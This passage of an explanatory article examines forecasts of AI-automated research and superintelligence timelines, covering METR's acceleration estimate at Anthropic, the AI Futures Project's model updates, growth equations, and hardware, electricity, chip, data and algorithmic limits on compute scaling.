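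OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which is closer to Greenblatt's definition of uplift. The median answers were about 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli converts both into an uplift of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of experimental compute cuts research speed by about 15%, and an uplift of 1.34 makes up for it. The headcount answer gives nearly the same result if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size.

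On the same assumptions, an uplift of 7 implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim. An uplift of 12 implies that Anthropic would accept even larger losses, so the poll results are hard to take literally.

But OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while Anthropic's staff compared AI with no AI. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.4 over no AI, the total uplift would be 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8, and the acceleration would be about 1.25 instead of 1.1. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3, but not by much. OpenAI could address this by asking its researchers to compare the newest AI with no AI.

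### Whether experimental compute explains the acceleration

Tadepalli's other main objection is that faster growth in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, may have contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which companies use to build the final model, but has not publicly ruled it out for experimental compute. If experimental compute reached twice its trend, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of 1.24 with no change in uplift. Tadepalli thinks some growth above trend is very likely, because when researchers become more productive, each computer produces more, so a sensible company gives them more computers.

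Both causes could contribute. The table shows how much uplift would be enough to explain different levels of acceleration, calculated with Greenblatt's formula and without Cotra's correction for harder ideas.

| Acceleration to explain | Uplift needed with experimental compute on trend | Uplift needed with experimental compute at twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
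| 1.9 (METR's index estimate) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 10.8 | 6.1 |

With twice the usual experimental compute, an acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of only 2.7, close to Kwa's 2.5 from code output. METR's measurement of progress could therefore be right even if the uplift of 12 is badly exaggerated. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration would be harder to defend, because extra compute would have caused a substantial part of it. Cotra's correction would raise every number in the table, making the staff's reports look less extreme.

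Doubling experimental compute relative to trend would be difficult, though. Kwa puts the normal growth of computing power at about threefold a year, so experimental compute would have had to grow about sixfold in a year. Anthropic could have achieved part of that growth by moving computers from other uses. METR may also have seen evidence on this that it could not publish, since it looked at bottlenecks and much of that analysis is redacted. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

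Tadepalli uses Google DeepMind's recent progress to argue indirectly that AI uplift does not yet decide which company is ahead. Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. If uplift were decisive, the company with weaker AI research assistants should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that the gap between unreleased models may still be wide. A company that is behind can also catch up by copying methods that others have found, so this is fairly weak evidence about what drives progress at the frontier.

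How to divide the credit between AI and compute depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the growth in compute. Forecasters still have reason to separate the two, because computers cost money and take time to install, while uplift from AI can rise with every new model. Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing an index of its experimental compute growth since 2024, without revealing what the experiments were.

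## Modelling the path from automated research to superintelligence

METR's acceleration of about 2 describes research at one company in late 2026. To forecast a date for superintelligence from it, a forecaster has to know what happens as better AI speeds up the work of building still better AI. The speedup might compound until a year's progress takes a few weeks, or it might fade because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Forecasters have built several models of this feedback loop. The best known is from the AI Futures Project, which has published four updates since it released *AI 2027* in April 2025.

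### Earlier models based on computing power

The earliest models had no feedback loop. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the human brain does and predicted when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra instead estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* an AI comparable to the brain. Cotra also forecast improvements in algorithms, because a better algorithm lets a company train an equally capable AI with less computing power. Multiplying the computing power used in training by these efficiency gains gives *effective compute*, which later models also use. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

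Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model kept the comparison with the brain and added the feedback loop, in which each research task that AI takes over speeds up research, raising effective compute and letting AI take over more tasks. He divided AI research into many software and hardware tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. His original settings gave AGI in 2040.

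Both models predicted company spending and the price of computing well, but predicted algorithmic progress badly. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts actual algorithmic progress at 200% a year, while the models used 30%. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper on a single image-recognition task. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at 30% annual growth and 59,000 times as efficient at 200%.

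The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. Cotra has moved further toward short timelines, writing in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

### The growth equation

Whether acceleration compounds depends on a race between more research effort and harder problems. Davidson's model represents this with a type of equation that economists use for research in general. If *A* is the level of software and *E* is research effort, then *A* grows at the rate

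d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 − *b*) × *E*^*a*

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* × *E*^*a* / *A*^*b*, which is easier to interpret. The exponent *a* sets how much extra effort helps. With *a* = 0.6, doubling the effort makes research only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and queue for computers. The exponent *b* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *b* = 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% slower growth each time software gets twice as good.

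If people do all the research and their number never changes, each doubling of *A* takes 2^*b* times as long as the last. Companies have avoided that slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers.

Full automation makes effort depend on the software itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*), and each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. The table compares two values of *b*, assuming the first doubling takes four months.

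| With *a* = 0.6 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 2 months | 8 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings (software about 1,000 times better) | 30 months | 56 months |

Progress speeds up with *b* = 0.5 and slows down with *b* = 0.7, but the two are fairly close at first. Even with *b* = 0.7, software becomes 1,000 times better in under five years, which might be enough for superintelligence. With *b* = 0.5, doubling times shrink so fast that the equation reaches infinity after about five years. Real software can't improve infinitely, so physical limits would have to end the growth at some point.

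Nobody knows *a* and *b* well enough to say which column is right. Greenblatt's exponent on uplift plays much the same role as *a*, and he considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Across that range, with *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes between 15% more and 13% less time than the last. The equation also holds computing power fixed, but in practice companies would keep buying more.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

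The AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain and uses trends in AI performance to estimate how much effective compute each milestone needs. It runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

Stage 1 covers the automation of coding and ends with the automated coder. In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed how long the horizon would have to be for an automated coder. They then slowed the trend because growth in chips, investment and staff might slow, and sped it up because AI is starting to help with the research and each doubling of the horizon might be easier than the last.

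Stage 2 covers research taste and ends with the superhuman AI researcher. Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up experiments faster than it can find the computing power to run them, so it gains most by choosing better experiments. The model therefore measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In August 2026, Lifland's median guess was that the best researcher gets four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

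In stage 3, the takeoff, AI does all the research. Better research taste speeds up research, which improves taste further, while new ideas get harder to find. Using Lifland's settings from December 2025, the AI Futures Project found that if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings got shorter in 38% of runs. In the model behind *AI 2027*, the median settings made each doubling take about 30% less time than the last.

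The slower runs can still reach superintelligence with more computing power, though in some of them progress stalls until the company gets more. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

The forecasters acknowledge that they have data for only some of the inputs and rely on intuition for the rest.

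### How the dates moved before November 2026

The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland. They are for the automated coder unless the table names another milestone.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A rebuilt model, with less speedup from early AI help |
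| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | Probably 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explains that the team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. The article suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

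Critics of the original timelines model concentrated on its curve for time horizons. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the starting point hardly matters. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the target is 2,000 hours. An AI with a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach the target in 25 months, and an AI with a horizon of one second, 11,000 times shorter, would reach it in 36. The assumed shape of the curve therefore affects the forecast far more than anything METR measured.

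It is fair to object that nobody would assume the same shrinking doublings for such a weak AI, and that horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point, but neither objection supports the figure of 10%. To test how much depended on that figure, Kokotajlo later assumed ordinary exponential growth and left his other December settings unchanged. This delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it forward to 2030.

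The forecasting company FutureSearch also gave a longer estimate than the scenario's team. In December 2025, the team lengthened its own estimate. By then it had found a different mistake in its old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting *b* to zero in the growth equation. With any higher value, a one-off boost wears off as the problems get harder.

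With every input at Lifland's median, the rebuilt model moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from disappointing news about AI. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone, partly because the old code had a bug. Three other changes added roughly a year each: new estimates of various inputs, mainly about time horizons; slower expected growth in computing power and staff; and counting experimental compute as a separate input.

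The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, this time because of new evidence. METR's updated tasks and several new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project says that Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that cut alone moves the automated coder's arrival about six months earlier.

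No measurement could tell him whether one year or three was right, and this weakness led the team to look for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. They assumed that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The time remaining in August 2026 was therefore

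5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21 months

which gives May 2028. With the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives November 2027.

They also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after noticing that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead's first published forecast with the team had a median of January 2029.

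### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's report suggested that all these dates were too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, as METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% imply. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

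His August inputs suggest why. If the gain above 1 doubled every five months, a coding uplift of 2 in August would reach about 2.5 in November. Even if AI sped up every part of research by that much, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of only 1.4. An acceleration of 1.7 would require an uplift of about 3.7 across all research work, including the thinking and planning that AI had helped with least. This shows how far METR's estimate was from what the team expected, although Greenblatt's formula is not the AI Futures Model.

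The estimate also changed how reality compared with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The August update put AI's speedup of software research much further behind the scenario than most other measures. For the November update, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the team recreated the scenario's trend for this speedup and found that the trend reached 1.7 only around April 2027, which put reality five months ahead. The August estimate was probably too low, the November one too high, or both, since Anthropic is unlikely to have gone from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it in three months.

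The team then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July 2027, or September 2027 after allowing for uncertain inputs |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra index point brings | December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate; July 2027 if AI gave no real help a year earlier |
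| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, and they agree more closely than one would expect if they were. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several use METR's report directly. Davidson's simple model also gives 2027 only by assuming that better software can keep the takeoff going without more computing power, a question the growth equation leaves open. The straight extrapolations, by contrast, leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates are too late if the loop is compounding.

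The last row of the table gives the earliest date and needs the most care. The forecasters ran their existing model and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining runs, AI already matches the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. These runs also tend to have a fast takeoff, because the model links early milestones with rapid progress afterwards. Kokotajlo had questioned that link in December, suggesting that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so many computers would have accumulated by then. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that had to match only the November estimate.

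Discarding runs treats 1.7 as a known fact, although most of METR's best evidence for it is not public. If a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR would produce an estimate like this 60% of the time when the true speedup is at least 1.7, and 10% of the time when it is lower. Someone who started from 4% should then give a speedup that large a chance of

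(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Someone who trusted the August model less and started from 20% would end up at 60%. Starting from 20% seems more sensible for a model with so many guessed inputs, but having to start that low is also a reason to put less weight on February 2027. The team looked for the part of the model that had failed but reached no firm conclusion, so the surviving runs may contain the same fault.

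The final forecasts combine all the methods with the forecasters' own judgement. The forecasters all think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz largely agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

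### From AI research to expertise in everything

These forecasts leave only a few months between an AI that can do all AI research and one that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Tadepalli objects that METR's report has no bearing on this step. The AI Futures Model treats top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone that faster AI research will reach, but slow data collection in other fields could delay it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

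AI research is unusually easy for an AI to practise because a training run produces a score, often within hours or days, and the company running it owns all the records. A negotiator may not learn for years whether a deal was good, and the conversations behind it may never have been recorded. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore invent an excellent learning method and still have no data for teaching an AI to negotiate.

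The best answer is that people become experts with far less data than current AI needs. A lawyer can draft a good contract without having read millions of them, so a modest amount of existing data must be enough to learn from. An AI that surpassed every human researcher might discover how to learn as efficiently as people do. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and learning on the job the two most plausible limits of current methods, and expects AI to overcome such limits soon after it automates research. He also suggested that AI could make up for inefficient learning by pooling the experience of all its deployed copies. Mowshowitz likewise expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to the broader milestone, because its developer can use it to build better AI.

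This answer gives a good reason to expect that the data problem can be solved, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will be solved within months. The AI Futures Project itself calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". The model also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make his dates a bit later.

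Until August 2026 the model also left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with each new algorithm. Adding it made the takeoff somewhat slower, and the team acknowledged that it might have missed similar steps. To allow for them, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his runs. The model still leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which could speed up a longer takeoff.

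The speed of this step affects the 2027 forecast as much as the arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher does. Suppose a forecaster gives that researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance. This implies that if the first arrives that year, the second has a 71% chance of following before the year ends. A reader who accepts the 70% but gives the second only a 20% chance of following that quickly should give top-expert-dominating AI a 14% chance of arriving before 2028.

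## Checking a forecast against hardware and algorithmic limits

In all the takeoff models, AI progress depends on computing power, and most assume that companies can keep adding it quickly and that algorithms will keep making better use of it. These assumptions matter more for later dates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started building most of the large sites they will use in 2027, but a forecast for 2032 depends on sites, chips and loans that don't exist yet.

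### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the hardware is close to its limits. He argues from four premises in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025).

He starts from the claim that computation is physical. A chip has to move information to where it does arithmetic, and this takes longer over greater distances. A processor's large caches (on-chip memories) use the same technology as its small ones but are slower because they sit further from the core.

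Moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does, and the gap is growing. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than memory, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second), but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the best possible balance between moving data and processing it.

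The third premise is that chips' performance per dollar is no longer improving much. Dettmers dates the peak to about 2018. He attributes later gains to one-off features, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips into racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. For example, physicists need ever more expensive machines to test their basic theories. In AI, better chips used to supply much of this growth, so companies made steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending. Without better chips, spending itself has to grow exponentially. Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks the same constraint would apply to a superintelligence, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not improve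 itself without limit.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who also works on chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. His first main point, as summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is that large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and finished models often use less than 10% when they answer users. His second is that existing models don't yet reflect the latest hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and had not yet used the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips.

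Fu's figures are consistent with the point about moving data. Chips often stand idle while waiting for data, so some of the unused 80% of their capacity may be impossible to recover. Even perfect use would multiply effective computing power by only five, which would delay a hardware limit by one year at the current growth rate.

In January 2026, Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* and agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Dettmers's advice was to use AI agents "or be left behind". Fu said agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip does its work. Better kernels are one of the main ways to use idle capacity, so AI may help recover some of the waste that Fu describes.

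### What 2026 results say about the four premises

The premise about chips has held up worst. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It barely grew until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Dettmers could reply that Blackwell's support for 4-bit arithmetic was the last of his one-off features. Its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia has recently started shipping, will be a better test. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older model based on transistor size and the number of cores, also predicts that chip progress will stop, but between 2027 and 2035.

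Results on data movement support Fu. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew only 2.6-fold, so something other than arithmetic must have improved a lot. Epoch AI also measured how long models take to start answering as their input gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Such a large difference between leading companies makes it less likely that model design is already near its optimum, although other parts of the companies' systems might explain the difference.

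A year after Dettmers's essay, there is no plateau. METR's time horizons and its study of Anthropic both point to faster progress. But the two-year period in his prediction runs until the end of 2027, so the prediction has not yet failed.

Dettmers's premise that linear progress requires exponentially growing resources is very hard to test, because the result depends on how progress is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while training compute has grown fivefold a year, which fits the premise. But time horizons grew exponentially over the same period. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't rule out AGI, since steady progress reaches any fixed level if the resources last long enough.

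Dettmers includes physical work in his definition of AGI, and he doubts that robots will learn it cheaply, because data from the physical world is so expensive to collect. Tests of AI on software and mathematics provide no evidence about that. Someone could accept everything he says about robots and still expect AI to match people at most cognitive work by 2030.

### Limits on larger training runs

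The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run it lists is for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if this growth continues until 2030, runs could be about 3,000 times larger than today's. The recent trend is uncertain because companies have revealed little about their largest models since early 2025.

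In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table gives the paper's range for each limit. The last column shows when training compute would reach each end of that range if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level.

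| Limit | Largest run feasible by 2030, as estimated in 2024 (FLOP) | Years when the trend reaches that size |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with several sites working together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028 to 2033 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2030 to 2033 |

The trend would reach the central estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ in early 2029. Either growth slows before 2030, or the 2024 estimate was too low.

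The electricity supply could probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training run needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but better chips (a factor of 4), 8-bit arithmetic (2) and longer runs (3) would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. It would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. In later work with the power industry's research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

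The 2024 study projected that American data centres would grow by about 50 gigawatts in total by 2030. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, now expects the industry to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the older one covered only the United States. SemiAnalysis is less sure about 2028 and considers a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to American construction.

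Chips now look like the tighter limit. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. The main obstacles were the supply of fast memory and the specialised packaging that joins it to the processor. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

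Training runs cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. For now, the leading companies can take a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will need all of it in about three and a half years.

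Companies have also made training runs larger by training for longer, but this will soon stop helping. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a company would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips faster.

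Data is the least certain limit. Epoch AI's study put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, and guessed that images, audio and video might triple the usable supply. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the good public text written by people some time between 2026 and 2032. After that, companies will depend more on data that AI generates. In the later *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers describes a cheap way to generate it, which was to falsely tell a model that working code contained a bug, then train a smaller model on the improvements the first model made. The smaller model could rival or exceed its teacher on a company's private code. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the strongest models can learn as much from data they generate themselves as a small model can from a stronger one.

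Communication delay limits how much a company can gain from adding chips. Each training step has to wait for the previous one to finish. A company can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model very little. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected other limits to constrain training first. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP are inefficient on current hardware because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. The fivefold trend reaches that size in late 2027. This is the best support for Dettmers's timing, although a company could still pay for an inefficient run.

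Money may therefore be the most important limit. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that, by the third quarter, five of the largest spenders were on track to be investing more than their businesses brought in. If chips improve by 49% a year, spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year for computing power to grow fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach roughly a sixth of the world's output in 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

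A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2028 can accept this, because AI would by then be producing the growth that pays for more chips. It gives other forecasters good reason to expect computing power to grow more slowly around the end of the decade. Progress would still continue, since even constant spending keeps adding chips for years.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing power, but nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement in performance that added computing power doesn't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes doing this by finding either a newer model that matches an older one with less training compute or one that does better with the same amount. For example, if a new model matches a two-year-old one with an eighth of the compute,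 the compute needed has halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

The best-known estimate for language models, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, is also that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Forecasters often assume that the rate is the same for models of every size.

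Gundlach and colleagues challenged that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's work implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but they could at first account for less than 100-fold. The changes they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that further changes added less than another tenfold. Much of the gap came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. With both included, the gain reached several thousandfold for the largest models.

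Ho and colleagues considered gains that grow with scale, but left them out of their main model because the effect in their data was tiny. The newer result from Gundlach and colleagues seems more reliable because they trained models of different sizes to compare the algorithms directly, while Ho and colleagues had to use published models that differed in many ways at once.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show why this matters. If *C* is capability, *A* the quality of algorithms and *T* training compute, the usual assumption is *C* = *A* × *T*. The alternative is

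*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving the algorithms tenfold changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to exploit them. Increasing compute tenfold raises capability to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher who assumed the usual formula would attribute a tenfold gain to better algorithms, although nobody had invented anything.

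If this is roughly right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too, and automated researchers could not fully make up for it. But the same paper offers a more hopeful explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to build larger models. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. Past data can't separate the two explanations, because computing power grew throughout the period.

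### A forecast with half the growth in compute

Suppose a model requires 10,000 times the effective compute that companies had in December 2026. On current trends, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 14-fold. The time needed is

log(10,000) / log(14.1) = 3.5 years

which gives mid-2030. Now let compute take 10.4 months to double instead of 5.2. It then grows 2.2-fold a year, close to the growth in chip sales. The table shows the new date if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and if they slow down as much as compute does.

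| Growth in compute halves | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms also slow by half |
|---|---|---|
| At once | December 2031 | Late 2033 |
| At the end of 2028 | Early 2031 | Late 2031 |

An immediate slowdown delays the forecast by 1.5 or 3.5 years, depending on whether Gundlach's finding carries over to future algorithms. A slowdown at the end of 2028, which fits the evidence on chips and money better, delays it by about 0.5 to 1.5 years. A forecast that requires more effective compute would be delayed further. The calculation leaves out any speedup from AI doing research, which would bring all the dates forward.

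### Whether current methods lack something essential

Some sceptics think no amount of computing power will be enough to reach AGI, because current methods lack an ability it needs. They usually point to continual learning (getting better at a job while doing it), learning from as little data as people do, or a world model (an internal picture of how things work that lets an AI predict the results of its actions). LeCun has emphasised world models and proposed training AI to predict abstract features of what it observes instead of the next word. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

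The claim is testable if the sceptic names something AI will not be able to do. For continual learning, a company could give an agent the same job for six months and then compare it with a fresh copy that has only the agent's written notes. If the experienced agent does no better, it has learned nothing it could not write down. A person with six months' experience in a job would usually do much better than a newcomer who had only read their notes. For data efficiency, researchers could track how many examples a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill, as they already track how much compute it needs.

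Dettmers's experiments provide a little evidence about both learning on the job and learning from few examples. His team could adapt a model to a private body of code in a couple of days on one or a few chips, which is a crude way of learning on the job. But people had to prepare and run the training, and the model didn't learn from the work it did. With just 500 examples, a small model learned to search code almost as well as the best models. Learning to edit code took many more examples, so a model that learns one skill efficiently may not learn another efficiently.

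The evidence on world models is also mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models failed on unfamiliar problems and reasoned inconsistently over several steps. Those models are now old, and agents that complete a week's programming work must keep track of the effects of many actions. That ability may not extend beyond software, which is an unusually tidy environment where an agent can run the program and see what happens.

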